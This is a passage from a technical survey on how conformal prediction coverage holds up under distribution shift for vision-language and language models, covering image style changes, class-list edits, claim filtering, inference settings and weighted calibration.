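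In both studies, APS keeps its marginal coverage better than LAC, as it does with conventional classifiers. The studies differ on how much coverage APS keeps, which may be partly because of the models tested. According to Sharma and Dutta, the vision-language models in the other study were CLIP and MetaCLIP, a variant trained on a different collection of images. When Sharma and Dutta tested six models of similar size, these two had the highest APS coverage on ImageNet-A, at 0.82 and 0.83, while the other four were between 0.65 and 0.75. Fillioux and colleagues also report that adapting a vision-language model with a few labelled examples gives better conformal sets than using it zero-shot. Sharma and Dutta's results fit a weaker claim, that APS loses little marginal coverage under moderate changes of style. On ImageNet-A, OpenCLIP's coverage of 0.65 means that about 35% of its prediction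 sets omit the correct label, three and a half times the permitted rate.

### Classes with almost no coverage

Marginal coverage of 0.86 on sketches could mean that every class has coverage of about 0.86, or that most classes are well covered and some are not covered at all. Sharma and Dutta computed coverage for each class and found that the worst had zero coverage. With a thousand classes and only 50 sketches in each, however, some would have low measured coverage by chance.

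To estimate how low the worst class's coverage could fall by chance, they simulated a predictor whose true coverage is exactly 0.90 in every class. For each class, they drew the number of covered images from a binomial distribution with the actual number of images, then recorded the lowest coverage across classes. They took the 2.5th percentile of these minima over 10,000 simulations as the floor. With 50 images per class, the floor is about 0.70, so a predictor with even coverage would have any class below 0.70 in only about one simulation in forty.

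On ImageNet-Sketch, 10 to 12 percent of the classes were below the 0.70 floor with APS, depending on the model. An even drop in coverage cannot explain this. If all 1,000 classes had a true coverage of 0.86, about one would be expected to measure below 0.70, but Sharma and Dutta found more than a hundred. They also report that 41 to 44 percent of classes were below the 0.90 target, but this is much weaker evidence, because with 50 images per class, about 38 percent would measure below 0.90 even if every class had a true coverage of exactly 0.90.

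ImageNet-R has about 150 images per class, so its floor is higher, about 0.79. Only 1 to 7 percent of classes were below it. On sketches, RAPS left more classes below that dataset's floor than APS did. With CLIP, its smaller sets left 20 percent of classes below the floor, compared with 12 percent for APS.

Some of this unevenness exists before any change of style. On ordinary photographs, the worst class had APS coverage of about 0.20. Using a separate threshold for each class, computed from photographs, improved this but did not help on sketches. Kasa and Taylor found a similar pattern in PlantNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs in which a few species dominate. ResNet-152's LAC coverage was 0.899 over all photographs but 0.505 when every species was weighted equally.

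Raising the coverage target improves coverage of the failing classes, but it makes the prediction sets much larger. When Sharma and Dutta raised the target for CLIP from 0.90 to 0.99, coverage of the worst class on sketches rose from 0 to 0.02, and the average set grew from 27 classes to 140. At a target of 0.999, coverage of the worst class reached 0.31, with an average of 453 classes per set.

Model size and training data had little effect on the number of failing classes. Across three sizes of each model, 10 to 13 percent of classes were below the floor on sketches. Sharma and Dutta also tried three models trained on other image collections. The one trained on DFN-2B had the smallest sets of all six and was the second most accurate on photographs, but it had the largest share of failing classes, 14.5 percent.

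### Why photographs do not reveal which classes will fail

The classes with low coverage on sketches are mostly those that the model recognises poorly on sketches. The rank correlation between coverage and accuracy, which is 1 if both put the classes in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.68 to 0.72. Some correlation is inevitable. If the model's first choice is correct, APS can miss it only when the probability of that class alone exceeds the threshold, which leaves the set empty. Sets therefore contained the true class for 97 to 99 percent of correctly classified sketches, but for only 65 to 75 percent of the others. For CLIP, which classified about 48 percent of the sketches correctly, this gives

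0.48 × 0.98 + 0.52 × 0.75 = 0.86.

The first term adds little for a class whose sketches are nearly all misclassified. In the failing classes, the true class had a median rank of 5 to 9 in the model's list. The average set, at 27 classes, is large enough to include a class at those ranks, but set sizes vary widely, and nearly half of CLIP's sets on sketches contained five classes or fewer. When the model assigns high probability to a wrong class, the set is small and omits the true class.

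An operator with only labelled photographs cannot tell from the usual statistics which classes will have low coverage on sketches. Sharma and Dutta computed each class's coverage, accuracy, average confidence and average probability of the true class on photographs. The rank correlation of these four measures with coverage on sketches was only 0.06 to 0.19. A change of style affects classes differently. For example, colour may be enough to separate oranges from lemons in photographs, but a pencil sketch has no colour, so the accuracy of both classes on photographs would not show that they are harder to tell apart in sketches.

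Unlabelled sketches do not identify the worst classes either, because they show only which classes the model predicts. If the model mistakes most sketches of oranges for lemons, the operator sees many predicted lemons and few predicted oranges, but people might simply have drawn more lemons. Checking a second model is also of limited use, since the three models shared only about 30 percent of their worst classes. Sharma and Dutta point out that they tested simple measures, so a predictor that combines several of them might do better.

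The size of a prediction set gives some indication of which images are risky. On sketches, sets of more than 100 classes contained the true one only 59 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model. Sets with a single class, which is always the model's first choice, were right 89 to 92 percent of the time but made up only 18 to 41 percent of all sets. If the operator accepted sets of up to five classes and sent the rest to a person, 47 to 74 percent of the sketches would be accepted, with coverage of 0.88 to 0.90. A cut-off on the model's confidence performed about equally well. These measured values are not guaranteed, because selecting by set size changes the population. Images from the failing classes are also likely to be sent to review, so the rule may avoid some of these classes without covering them.

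### Corrupted images and other collections

Corruption makes it possible to increase a shift in steps. Sharma and Dutta applied Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Averaged over the three, APS coverage fell as follows from the mildest level to the harshest:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.905 | 0.866 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.884 | 0.756 |
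| SigLIP | 0.885 | 0.700 |

The harshest noise reduced coverage the most, to 0.53 for SigLIP. Under this noise, APS sets averaged between 146 and 271 classes, depending on the model, so larger sets did not prevent the loss of coverage. LAC coverage dropped to between 0.15 and 0.32 under strong corruption.

They repeated the test on Stanford Cars (196 car models) and Food-101 (101 dishes), calibrating on clean photographs and testing on heavily blurred ones. In the table, "failing classes" are those below the simulated floor of 0.69 for the cars and 0.83 for the dishes.

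| Data | Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, blurred | APS coverage, blurred | Classes per set | Failing classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | CLIP | 64% | 31% | 0.857 | 24.8 | 10% |
| Cars | OpenCLIP | 88% | 57% | 0.792 | 6.7 | 20% |
| Cars | SigLIP | 91% | 56% | 0.785 | 10.7 | 25% |
| Food | CLIP | 88% | 59% | 0.931 | 11.8 | 1% |
| Food | OpenCLIP | 87% | 61% | 0.807 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Food | SigLIP | 92% | 60% | 0.881 | 8.5 | 18% |

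On blurred food, all three models had an accuracy of about 60 percent, but coverage ranged from 0.81 to 0.93, so an operator could not have predicted coverage from accuracy alone. CLIP became less confident as it made more errors, and its prediction sets grew enough to raise coverage above the target. OpenCLIP stayed more confident, with fewer than four dishes per set, and more than half of all dishes fell below the floor.

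Marginal coverage can also stay on target while the model deteriorates. On car images at the first three levels of blur, CLIP's coverage stayed at about 0.91, while its accuracy fell from 62 to 49 percent and its average prediction set grew from 3.8 to 8.8 classes. About 5 percent of classes had coverage below the floor throughout. CLIP's worst class had a coverage of 0.18 even on clean photographs, so some classes can have low coverage because they are hard to distinguish, without any change in the images.

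### Class scores that do not add up to one

The formula that turns CLIP's similarities into probabilities is called a softmax, and OpenCLIP uses it too. SigLIP works differently. Its training treats each pairing of an image and a text as a separate yes-or-no question, and it gives class y the score

σ(z_y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_y)),

where z_y is the scaled similarity plus a constant. The scores for one image do not have to add up to one. Several can be close to one if several descriptions fit, and all can be close to zero if none does.

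With softmax probabilities, the running total that APS computes is the model's estimate of the chance that the true class is among those added so far. With independent scores, the running total is not a probability, and the total over all classes differs between images. Suppose the APS threshold is 0.65. A clear photograph of a lynx scores 0.60 for "lynx" and 0.10 for "tabby cat". Adding "tabby cat" would bring the total to 0.70, above the threshold, so the set contains only "lynx". A rough sketch of a lynx scores 0.02 for "lynx", and the scores for all 1,000 classes add up to only 0.05. The total never reaches 0.65, so the set contains every class.

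Sharma and Dutta's measurements show the same effect. With SigLIP's original scores, APS sets averaged 568 of the 1,000 classes on photographs, 721 on ImageNet-V2 and 940 on sketches. Coverage on sketches was 0.988, but the sets contained nearly every class. The coverage guarantee for exchangeable data still holds, since it applies to any fixed score, but sets this large are useless. Applying a softmax to the values z_y before computing APS, as in all the SigLIP results above, reduced the average set on photographs from 568 classes to five.

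LAC does not have this problem because it scores each class separately. With the original scores, its sets averaged four classes on ImageNet-V2 and two on sketches. A strong enough penalty in RAPS also limits set size, to 42 and 64 classes, but at λ = 0.001 RAPS still included 619 classes on sketches.

### Changing the list of class names

The user of a zero-shot classifier defines the classes by typing their names, and can add more at any time without retraining. A longer list changes the scores even if the images stay the same, because the softmax divides by a sum over all names. Suppose the new names add to this sum an amount equal to a + b times its old value, where a comes from names that rank above the true class and b from names that rank below it. If the true class had probability p and APS score A, the new scores are

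LAC: 1 − p / (1 + a + b)

APS: (A + a) / (1 + a + b).

Adding class names can only raise the LAC score of the true class, but it lowers the APS score if enough of the added weight ranks below the true class. For example, a model might give a picture of a lynx probabilities of 0.50 for "tabby cat", 0.30 for "lynx" and 0.20 for all other classes combined. With thresholds of 0.75 for LAC and 0.90 for APS, both prediction sets include "lynx". If the user then adds names that increase the softmax denominator by half, all ranking below "lynx", the probability of "lynx" drops to 0.20. Its LAC score rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so the LAC set no longer includes it. Its APS score falls from 0.80 to 0.53, so the APS set still does.

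Sharma and Dutta calibrated on part of ImageNet's class list and then expanded the list to all 1,000 names, while the test images still came only from the original part. Adding 250 names to 750 lowered LAC coverage by less than two percentage points. Adding 750 names to 250 lowered it by 11 to 12 points, from 0.90 to just under 0.80. The largest loss with APS was 3.7 points. Most of the added names apparently ranked below the true class, as expected with a random selection. Adding near-synonyms or closely related species may lower coverage more, because such names can rank above the true one.

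This type of change is easier to repair than a change of style. The user can run the same calibration images through the model with the new list and compute a new threshold. No new labels are needed as long as the old ones are still correct. In Sharma and Dutta's test, recalibrating with the full list brought coverage back to about 0.90.

However, changing the list of names may make the old labels incorrect, because the list also defines the possible answers. If the user adds "bobcat" to a list that already has "lynx", "bobcat" becomes the more precise answer for some images labelled "lynx". This is concept shift, and someone has to relabel those images before the user can recalibrate.

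Images whose true class is missing from the list of class names are a separate problem. A prediction set can contain only listed names, so if 15 percent of deployment images belong to unlisted classes, coverage cannot exceed 85 percent at any threshold. Adding the missing names makes it possible to cover these images. But the calibration data contain no examples of them, so a threshold computed from the old classes does not guarantee coverage for the new ones until the user has labelled some.

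## Generated answers and changes of prompt or inference settings

A zero-shot classifier scores every class name on its list, but a vision-language model that generates text has too many possible answers to score them all. Conformal methods handle this by limiting the answer to a few options, by sampling several answers and choosing among them, or by removing doubtful claims from text the model has already written. In each case, the scores depend on the prompt and inference settings as well as the image.

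### Multiple-choice answers

For a multiple-choice question, the model receives the image, the question and the lettered options, and is told to reply with one letter. LAC or APS then works as before, using the model's probabilities for the letters in place of class probabilities. Each question, with its image and options, is one exchangeable unit. If several questions share an image, their scores are correlated, like those of fields on one page, so it is safer to treat the image and all its questions as one unit.

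*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 vision-language models on six datasets of exam questions, school science, mathematics and medical images, with a coverage target of 0.90. LAC gave the smallest prediction sets for most models. With InternVL3 8B, the most accurate model tabulated, LAC sets averaged 1.0 option on ScienceQA and 6.8 on the much harder MMMU-Pro. The model answered 90.4 percent of ScienceQA questions correctly, so its first choice alone was almost enough to meet the target.

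The comparison uses LAC, APS and a third score, the gap between the two highest probabilities. The printed formula for this third score gives the same value for every option of a question, so a prediction set would contain either all the options or none. The reported sets, some of which average close to one option, do not fit that formula, so the code presumably used a different one.

Azad and colleagues split the datasets in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Coverage reached 90 percent in most cases and fell slightly short in the rest. This is the expected result for exchangeable data, so it doesn't show whether a threshold calibrated on school science data would hold for medical images. Using the threshold on another dataset would also change the prompt, because each dataset had its own system message. For example, one told the model to act as a medical image diagnostician.

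Sixteen of the models provide token probabilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 do not, so Azad and colleagues instructed these two models to produce substitutes. This makes the wording of the instruction part of the score function.

### Filtering the claims in a description

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, apply conformal prediction to longer texts.

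1. The vision-language model describes the image.
2. A language model splits the description into single claims, such as "the total is 48.20".
3. A scoring model rates how well each claim fits the image.
4. A filter keeps the claims that score above a threshold τ and merges them into the final text.

Calibrating τ requires a label for each claim about the calibration images and a loss for each error, for example 3 for an invented object and 1 for a wrong colour. A text's loss is the sum over its claims. For each image, one finds the lowest τ at which the remaining claims have a total loss of at most a limit λ that the user chooses. With 400 images and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 361st smallest of these values. If the calibration images and a new image are exchangeable, the final text for the new image has a loss of at most λ with probability at least 90 percent.

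The exchangeable unit is an image with its prompt and all the claims about the image, just as a whole receipt can be one data point.

If λ is zero, no errors are allowed in the final text. Each image's value of τ is then the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim, so a few confident mistakes can force the filter to remove almost everything. This happened with LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, on photographs. The filter removed 95.3 percent of the wrong claims, but only about 34 percent of the claims it removed were wrong. When Li and colleagues removed claims at random for comparison, the share of removed claims that were wrong works out at about a third, so the filter must have removed roughly nine tenths of all claims. Their abstract gives 87.8 percent as the error rate of LLaVA-1.5's claims, but according to the body of the paper, this is the share of descriptions with at least one error.

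The guarantee treats an empty text as free of errors. According to Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, this filter left nothing for 57 percent of the photographs. They replace the external scoring model with a question to the vision-language model itself, which asks whether a claim is true given the image. The score is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

This score reduced the share of empty texts to 25 percent for LLaVA-1.5 on photographs. It separated right from wrong claims less well on scanned invoices from the SROIE collection, with an AUC of 0.73 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.68 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision.

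Unlike Li and colleagues, Atabuzzaman and colleagues control the share of wrong claims among those kept, averaged over images. This share is not monotone in the threshold, so they use a form of Learn-then-Test. They test each threshold at 10 percent, but correcting for up to 20,000 thresholds raises the guaranteed level to 17 percent. With 400 images and δ = 0.10, the corrected safety margin is √(ln(200,000)/800), or 0.124, so even a threshold with no errors in the calibration data could not pass at 10 percent. Testing only 20 thresholds would reduce the margin to 0.081. Fixing them in advance would also meet a condition of Learn-then-Test that the study violates by taking its thresholds from the calibration scores.

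Empty texts again count as having no errors, which lowers the average. On 100 test invoices, an average of 7.5 percent of the claims in LLaVA-1.5's texts were wrong, but 40 percent of the texts were empty. Among the texts with any claims left, the average was 12.5 percent. A guarantee of at most 17 percent over all invoices would allow an average of 28 percent among these nonempty texts.

The labels in both studies come mainly from other AI models. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label the invoices and the captions of birds, cars and dogs. A person who checked 372 claims agreed with 86 percent of its labels. Random labelling errors make the filter stricter. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the labels for photographs, the share of empty texts rose from 25 to 68 percent. Labels that miss errors in the generated text would make the filter less strict, as with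 Gurram's receipts.

Both papers calibrate on 400 images from the same collection as the test images, for both photographs and invoices, so their results do not show whether a threshold set on one collection works on another. With LLaVA-1.5, correct claims had an average score of 0.86 on both photographs and invoices, but wrong claims averaged 0.66 on photographs and 0.77 on invoices. A threshold set on photographs might therefore let more wrong claims through on invoices. The averages are not enough to establish this, because the threshold for photographs was 0.94 and only the highest-scoring wrong claims exceed it.

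### The same inputs with different settings

The scores can change even if the questions, images and correct answers stay the same. Suppose a model gives three options raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At different temperatures T, the softmax turns them into these probabilities:

| Option | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

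Answer B has a LAC score of 0.76 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.80 calibrated at T = 1, the prediction set at that temperature contains A and B. If someone lowers the temperature to 0.5 after calibration, the set contains only A, so it misses the correct answer if that answer is B.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how much coverage falls when inference settings change. They tested eight small language models on four text-only datasets, combining four temperatures from 0.5 to 2 with three levels of quantisation (16, 8 and 4 bits). Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. The questions, prompts and trained models were the same in all 12 configurations.

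The table shows LAC coverage, averaged over the eight models, when deployment uses 4-bit weights and T = 0.5 and the target is 0.90. The last two columns give the average and lowest coverage when the threshold comes from one of the other 11 configurations.

| Dataset | Same configuration | Other, average | Other, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
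| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 classes) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

In the worst case on MMLU-Pro, the average prediction set shrank from 7.1 options to 2.6, and nearly half of the sets no longer contained the correct answer. An operator who saw only the sets might conclude that the model had become more certain.

Coverage sometimes rose instead, averaging 0.946 under mismatched thresholds with Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that predicts the direction, but for LAC it seems to depend on how often the model's first choice is correct. Lowering the temperature always raises the probability of that choice. If it is correct more than 90 percent of the time, as it was here, the 90 percent threshold falls among the scores of correct first choices, and lowering the temperature reduces these scores.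 On harder tasks, the threshold depends on questions where the model gives the correct answer a low probability, and lowering the temperature reduces that probability further.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that quantisation and temperature can each cause a loss on their own. But their averages do not isolate quantisation, because even at a fixed deployment temperature, some of the mismatched thresholds were set at other temperatures. Their detailed results for Qwen2.5-3B on DBPedia-14 suggest that quantisation does have a separate effect. At T = 0.5, 90 percent coverage required an average of 1.66 classes with 4-bit weights and about 1.13 with 8-bit or 16-bit weights.

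If the deployed configuration can vary, the operator can compute a threshold for each one and use the highest. This guarantees coverage in every configuration on the list, but it can make the prediction sets larger. For Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14, the average set grew from 3.5 to 6.0 of the 14 classes. Pooling the calibration data from all configurations guarantees coverage only on average over the same mixture of configurations. On MMLU-Pro, the pooled threshold had a coverage of 0.686 in the 4-bit configuration with T = 0.5. Operators who can read the raw scores can avoid the temperature problem by computing nonconformity scores at T = 1, whatever temperature they use to generate text.

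These losses may be larger or smaller for vision-language models, which the audit did not include. But the letter probabilities in multiple-choice tests with images come from the same kind of softmax, so changing the temperature shifts their scores in the same way.

### Prompt wording

Rewording a prompt can also change the order of the candidate answers. A weak answer may rank first with one wording and last with another, so a score from a single prompt cannot distinguish it from an answer that ranks high every time. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, obtain several scores for each candidate, for example from paraphrased prompts, and calculate an r-value that penalises candidates whose rank fluctuates.

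For K candidates, their simplest version counts how often each candidate is among the top k. The r-value is the smallest k/K at which this share reaches a required level. The method varies that level with k, but the following example keeps it at 75 percent. Four answers receive ratings out of 10 under four prompts:

| Answer | Ratings | Average | r-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 0.50 |
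| B | 10, 10, 3, 3 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0.75 |
| D | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

B has the highest average but is last under half of the prompts, so its r-value is worse than C's. Split conformal prediction then uses the r-value as the nonconformity score. Zeng and colleagues report that this keeps coverage at the target and makes the sets smaller when the fluctuations help identify wrong answers. If correct answers are often the unstable ones, the threshold rises and the sets may grow. A theorem in the paper gives conditions for smaller sets, but one condition is already close to that conclusion, because it requires the r-value to let in wrong candidates no more often than the ordinary score does.

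The coverage guarantee still requires exchangeable data, and the operator must generate paraphrases the same way in calibration and deployment, because an r-value computed from ten prompts is a different score function from one computed from two. A simpler option is to draw a prompt at random from a fixed list for every image, in both calibration and deployment. Coverage then holds on average over the list but may be lower for some prompts. Neither approach guarantees coverage for a prompt written later.

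### Repeated sampling

For open questions, a common approach is to sample several responses and treat the distinct answers as candidates, so the prediction set can contain only answers that were sampled. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, derive the lowest error level this allows. If 12 of 100 calibration questions have no correct answer among their samples, that level is 12/101, or 11.9 percent, so a target of 90 percent coverage cannot be met even by including every sampled answer. When the deployment questions are harder than the calibration questions, more of them have no correct answer among their samples, and no new threshold can restore the lost coverage.

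The usual score for a sampled answer is its frequency among the samples. Wang and colleagues combine it with a score from the language model's internal layers. At each layer, they measure how much easier the words of the answer are to predict when the model has seen the question than when it has not. They add up these differences over all layers and rescale the totals within each question, so that the lowest-scoring response gets 0 and the highest about 1. The final score is the average of the rescaled total and the frequency.

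The rescaling removes differences in level between subjects, which may make the score more stable under shift. It also removes any sign that all the answers to a question are poor. As printed, the formula can score a unanimous answer below a majority answer on multiple-choice questions, where each response is a single letter. If all samples agree, their totals are identical and the rescaled value is 0, so the answer scores only 0.5. An answer with 60 percent of the samples and the highest total scores about 0.8.

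Wang and colleagues tested transfer by calibrating on one MMLU-Pro subject and testing on another, again with text only. They report that their score improved the trade-off between coverage and set size most clearly in this setting, but they do not claim that it restores the coverage guarantee. An alternative is to weight the calibration questions by their similarity to the new subject, but Wang and colleagues warn that similar wording is often a poor guide to reliability.

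### What has to stay fixed

The calibration result belongs to the whole procedure that turns an image into a score. An operator therefore needs to record the following settings and keep them the same in deployment:

| Setting | What a change can do |
|---|---|
| Model version, including fine-tuning and quantisation | Alters the probabilities for the same input |
| Prompt, including the system message, examples and order of options | Alters the probabilities and the ranking of answers |
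| Image resolution, cropping and compression | Makes small print or details unreadable |
| Text-recognition software and its settings | Alters the words and positions the model receives |
| Decoding settings, including temperature, number of samples and maximum length | Alters the scores or the pool of possible answers |
| Models and prompts that split and score claims | Alters the claims and their scores |

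There appear to be no published measurements of how much coverage is lost when image resolution or text recognition changes after calibration. When a model runs on a provider's servers, the operator may not control its version. Atabuzzaman and colleagues say that any update to the model requires recalibration, including tuning it on a few labelled examples. Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend that studies state which configurations their coverage figures apply to and test the ones that may vary in use.

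Recalibrating after a deliberate change takes little work for multiple-choice questions and document fields, because the operator can reuse the existing labels, as after a change in the list of class names. Generated descriptions take more work, because a new model or prompt produces new, unlabelled claims. In the study by Li and colleagues, three quarters of the descriptions by Llama-3.2-11B-Vision contained at least ten claims. At that rate, 400 calibration images would require at least 3,000 new labels after every change.

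## Reweighting the calibration data

New labels cost money, so a company whose incoming documents have changed may want to reuse its old ones. This can work if the kinds of input are the same and only their proportions have changed. For this case, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It weights each calibration example by how common such inputs are in deployment relative to calibration, then uses a weighted quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold. As Angelopoulos and Bates explain, the threshold rises if harder inputs have become more common and falls if easier ones have. The right input-dependent weights remove the loss of coverage, which the fixed weights in the total variation bound only limit.

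### Weighted exchangeability

Data points z₁, …, zₙ are weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

w₁(z₁) · … · wₙ(zₙ) · g(z₁, …, zₙ),

where g does not depend on the order of the points. If every weight function equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability.

Under covariate shift, the calibration examples are drawn independently from one distribution and the new input comes from another, but the relation between input and answer stays the same. Only the new input then needs a weight function other than 1, which is the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of inputs in calibration and q is their density in deployment. A ratio of 2 means that inputs like x are twice as common in deployment as in calibration. The ratio must be finite, so every kind of input that occurs in deployment must also be possible in calibration.

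For a new input x, let W = w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x). Weighted conformal prediction gives the i-th calibration score the share w(Xᵢ)/W and places the new input's share, w(x)/W, at infinity. Multiplying every ratio by the same constant doesn't change these shares. The threshold is the smallest value at which the accumulated share reaches 1 − α. If all ratios are equal, each share is 1/(n + 1) and the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

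The proof that coverage is at least 1 − α replaces the equally likely ranks of the ordinary proof with weighted ones.

1. Take the n + 1 inputs and their answers as an unordered collection, in which any pair could be the new one.
2. The pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) has density p(xᵢ)·p(yᵢ | xᵢ) in calibration and q(xᵢ)·p(yᵢ | xᵢ) in deployment, which is w(xᵢ) times as much. This line uses covariate shift, because the factor p(yᵢ | xᵢ) has to be the same in both.
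3. If the i-th pair is the new one, the joint density is w(xᵢ) times the product of all n + 1 calibration densities. That product is the same for every i, so the i-th pair is the new one with probability w(xᵢ)/W.
4. The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities, and it exceeds their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at most α.
5. Since nobody knows the new score, the method moves its share to infinity. This can only raise the threshold, so the bound still holds.

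### Scans and photographs

Suppose a company's 100 calibration receipts are 80 scans and 20 photographs, the same mix it used to receive. Staff then start using a phone app, and the mix in deployment becomes 30 percent scans and 70 percent photographs. Within each type, the receipts look the same as before. The density ratio is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for a scan and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 for a photograph, so the weights of the calibration receipts add up to 80 × 0.375 + 20 × 3.5 = 100. If the new receipt is a photograph, the total weight W is 103.5. The new receipt and each calibration photograph then have 3.4 percent of the total weight, and each calibration scan has 0.36 percent.

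At α = 0.10, nine calibration receipts score above the threshold set by ordinary split conformal prediction. If six of these are photographs and three are scans, the prediction sets miss the correct answer for about 30 percent of photographs and 4 percent of scans, so coverage with the new mix is about 78 percent.

The weighted method allows a total share of up to 10 percent above the threshold. A new photograph counts for 3.4 percent, and two calibration photographs would bring the total to 10.1 percent, so at most one of the 20 calibration photographs can score above the threshold. A new scan counts for only 0.4 percent, so up to two calibration photographs can. The threshold therefore depends on the new input. Because the groups are known here, the company could also calibrate each one separately.

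If the new input's share exceeds α, the calibration scores together have a share of less than 1 − α, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every candidate. At α = 0.10, this happens when the new input weighs more than a ninth as much as all the calibration examples combined. If only six of the 100 calibration receipts had been photographs, each photograph would weigh 0.70/0.06 = 11.7. A new photograph would then have a share of 10.4 percent, and its prediction set would contain every candidate. With seven photographs, the threshold is finite, but it is at least as high as the highest score among the seven.

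### Coverage with a single calibration set

Weighting makes coverage vary more between calibration sets, because a few heavily weighted examples largely determine the threshold. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σᵢ w(Xᵢ))² / Σᵢ w(Xᵢ)².

For the receipts, n_eff is 100² / (80 × 0.375² + 20 × 3.5²), or about 39. Tibshirani and colleagues checked this formula on sound measurements from NASA aerofoils. They ran the weighted method on shifted data, then the ordinary method on unshifted data with only n_eff calibration examples, and found that coverage varied by almost the same amount in both.

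The formula ignores which inputs the prediction sets miss. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, takes this into account. When misses fall on the inputs with the largest density ratios, the variance of coverage between large calibration sets is about σ²/n, with

σ² = α²K² + (1 − 2α)·α·T.

Here K² is the average squared ratio over calibration inputs, and T is the average ratio over the share α of deployment inputs with the largest ratios. For the receipts, K² is 2.56, and T is 3.5 because photographs make up far more than 10 percent of deployment. These values give σ² = 0.31, compared with 0.09 for unweighted data. If all the misses are photographs, the 100 weighted receipts are equivalent to only about 29 unweighted ones.

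Pournaderi's example is a subgroup that makes up 0.05 percent of the calibration population and about 1 percent of deployment. The density ratio is 21 inside the subgroup and 0.99 outside it. Under a bound based on the largest ratio, the calibration set is effectively 21 times smaller. But the subgroup's share of deployment is below the permitted miss rate of 5 percent, so T is only 5.2, which makes the calibration set effectively about 5 times smaller.

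A company can use his bound to choose a stricter level that makes low coverage unlikely. Suppose it runs the method at 95 percent to be 90 percent sure that its one calibration set leads to coverage of at least 90 percent. With the mix of scans and photographs above, the bound requires about 600 calibration receipts, compared with about 170 without a shift. Both figures assume that the company knows the density ratio.

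### Estimating the density ratio

A classifier can estimate the unknown density ratio of whole page images from unlabelled deployment inputs. The operator marks calibration inputs with 0 and deployment inputs with 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart, usually on embeddings, the vectors that an encoder produces from images or text. If the classifier estimates that an input has probability c of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c), up to a constant that cancels.

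Weighting worked well on the aerofoil data, which had 1,503 records with five input variables. Tibshirani and colleagues used a quarter of the records for calibration and created the shift by resampling the test records. Over 5,000 random splits with a target of 90 percent, average coverage was 82.2 percent without weights, 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with weights estimated using either a logistic regression or a random forest. In about 2 percent of cases, the random forest gave a probability of exactly 1 and hence an infinite weight, so they restricted its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

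Errors in the weights can reduce coverage. Lei and Candès proved, as Pournaderi reports, that estimated weights ŵ cost at most

½ · E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where the average is over calibration inputs and both ratios average 1. This is the total variation distance between the actual deployment distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply. If the company assumed equal numbers of scans and photographs, its weights would be 0.625 and 2.5, and the bound on the loss would be 0.20. Without any weights the bound would be 0.50. An operator cannot compute it in practice, since it contains the true ratio.

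The estimated ratio is very sensitive to probabilities near 1. A classifier's estimates are hardly precise enough to separate 0.99 from 0.999, but the weight changes from 99 to 999. High-dimensional inputs produce probabilities near 1 even when each feature barely changes, because small differences add up. Suppose an embedding has independent, normally distributed features, and deployment shifts the mean of each by a tenth of a standard deviation. With d features, the average squared ratio is exp(0.01·d). The effective sample size is then about 95 percent of the calibration set for five features, 37 percent for 100 and 2 percent for 384, a common length for text embeddings. These figures are for the exact ratio and exclude estimation error.

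Much of this loss may be unnecessary, because the classifier also detects differences that don't affect the scores, such as a new paper colour.

Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using a simpler variable when the shift acts only through that variable. For the receipts, only the share of photographs has changed, so the company needs that share in calibration and in deployment, instead of the density of images. This requires photographs in deployment to look like those in calibration. Suppose the weighted threshold covers 97 percent of scans and 87 percent of photographs like those in calibration, which gives 90 percent overall. If customers start taking photographs in poor light and coverage on photographs falls to 75 percent, overall coverage drops to about 82 percent, even though the weights for scans and photographs are exactly right.

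Basing the weights on a simple variable keeps them moderate but may miss important differences between the calibration and deployment data. Using a detailed embedding captures more of those differences but produces extreme weights.

### Variants for high-dimensional inputs

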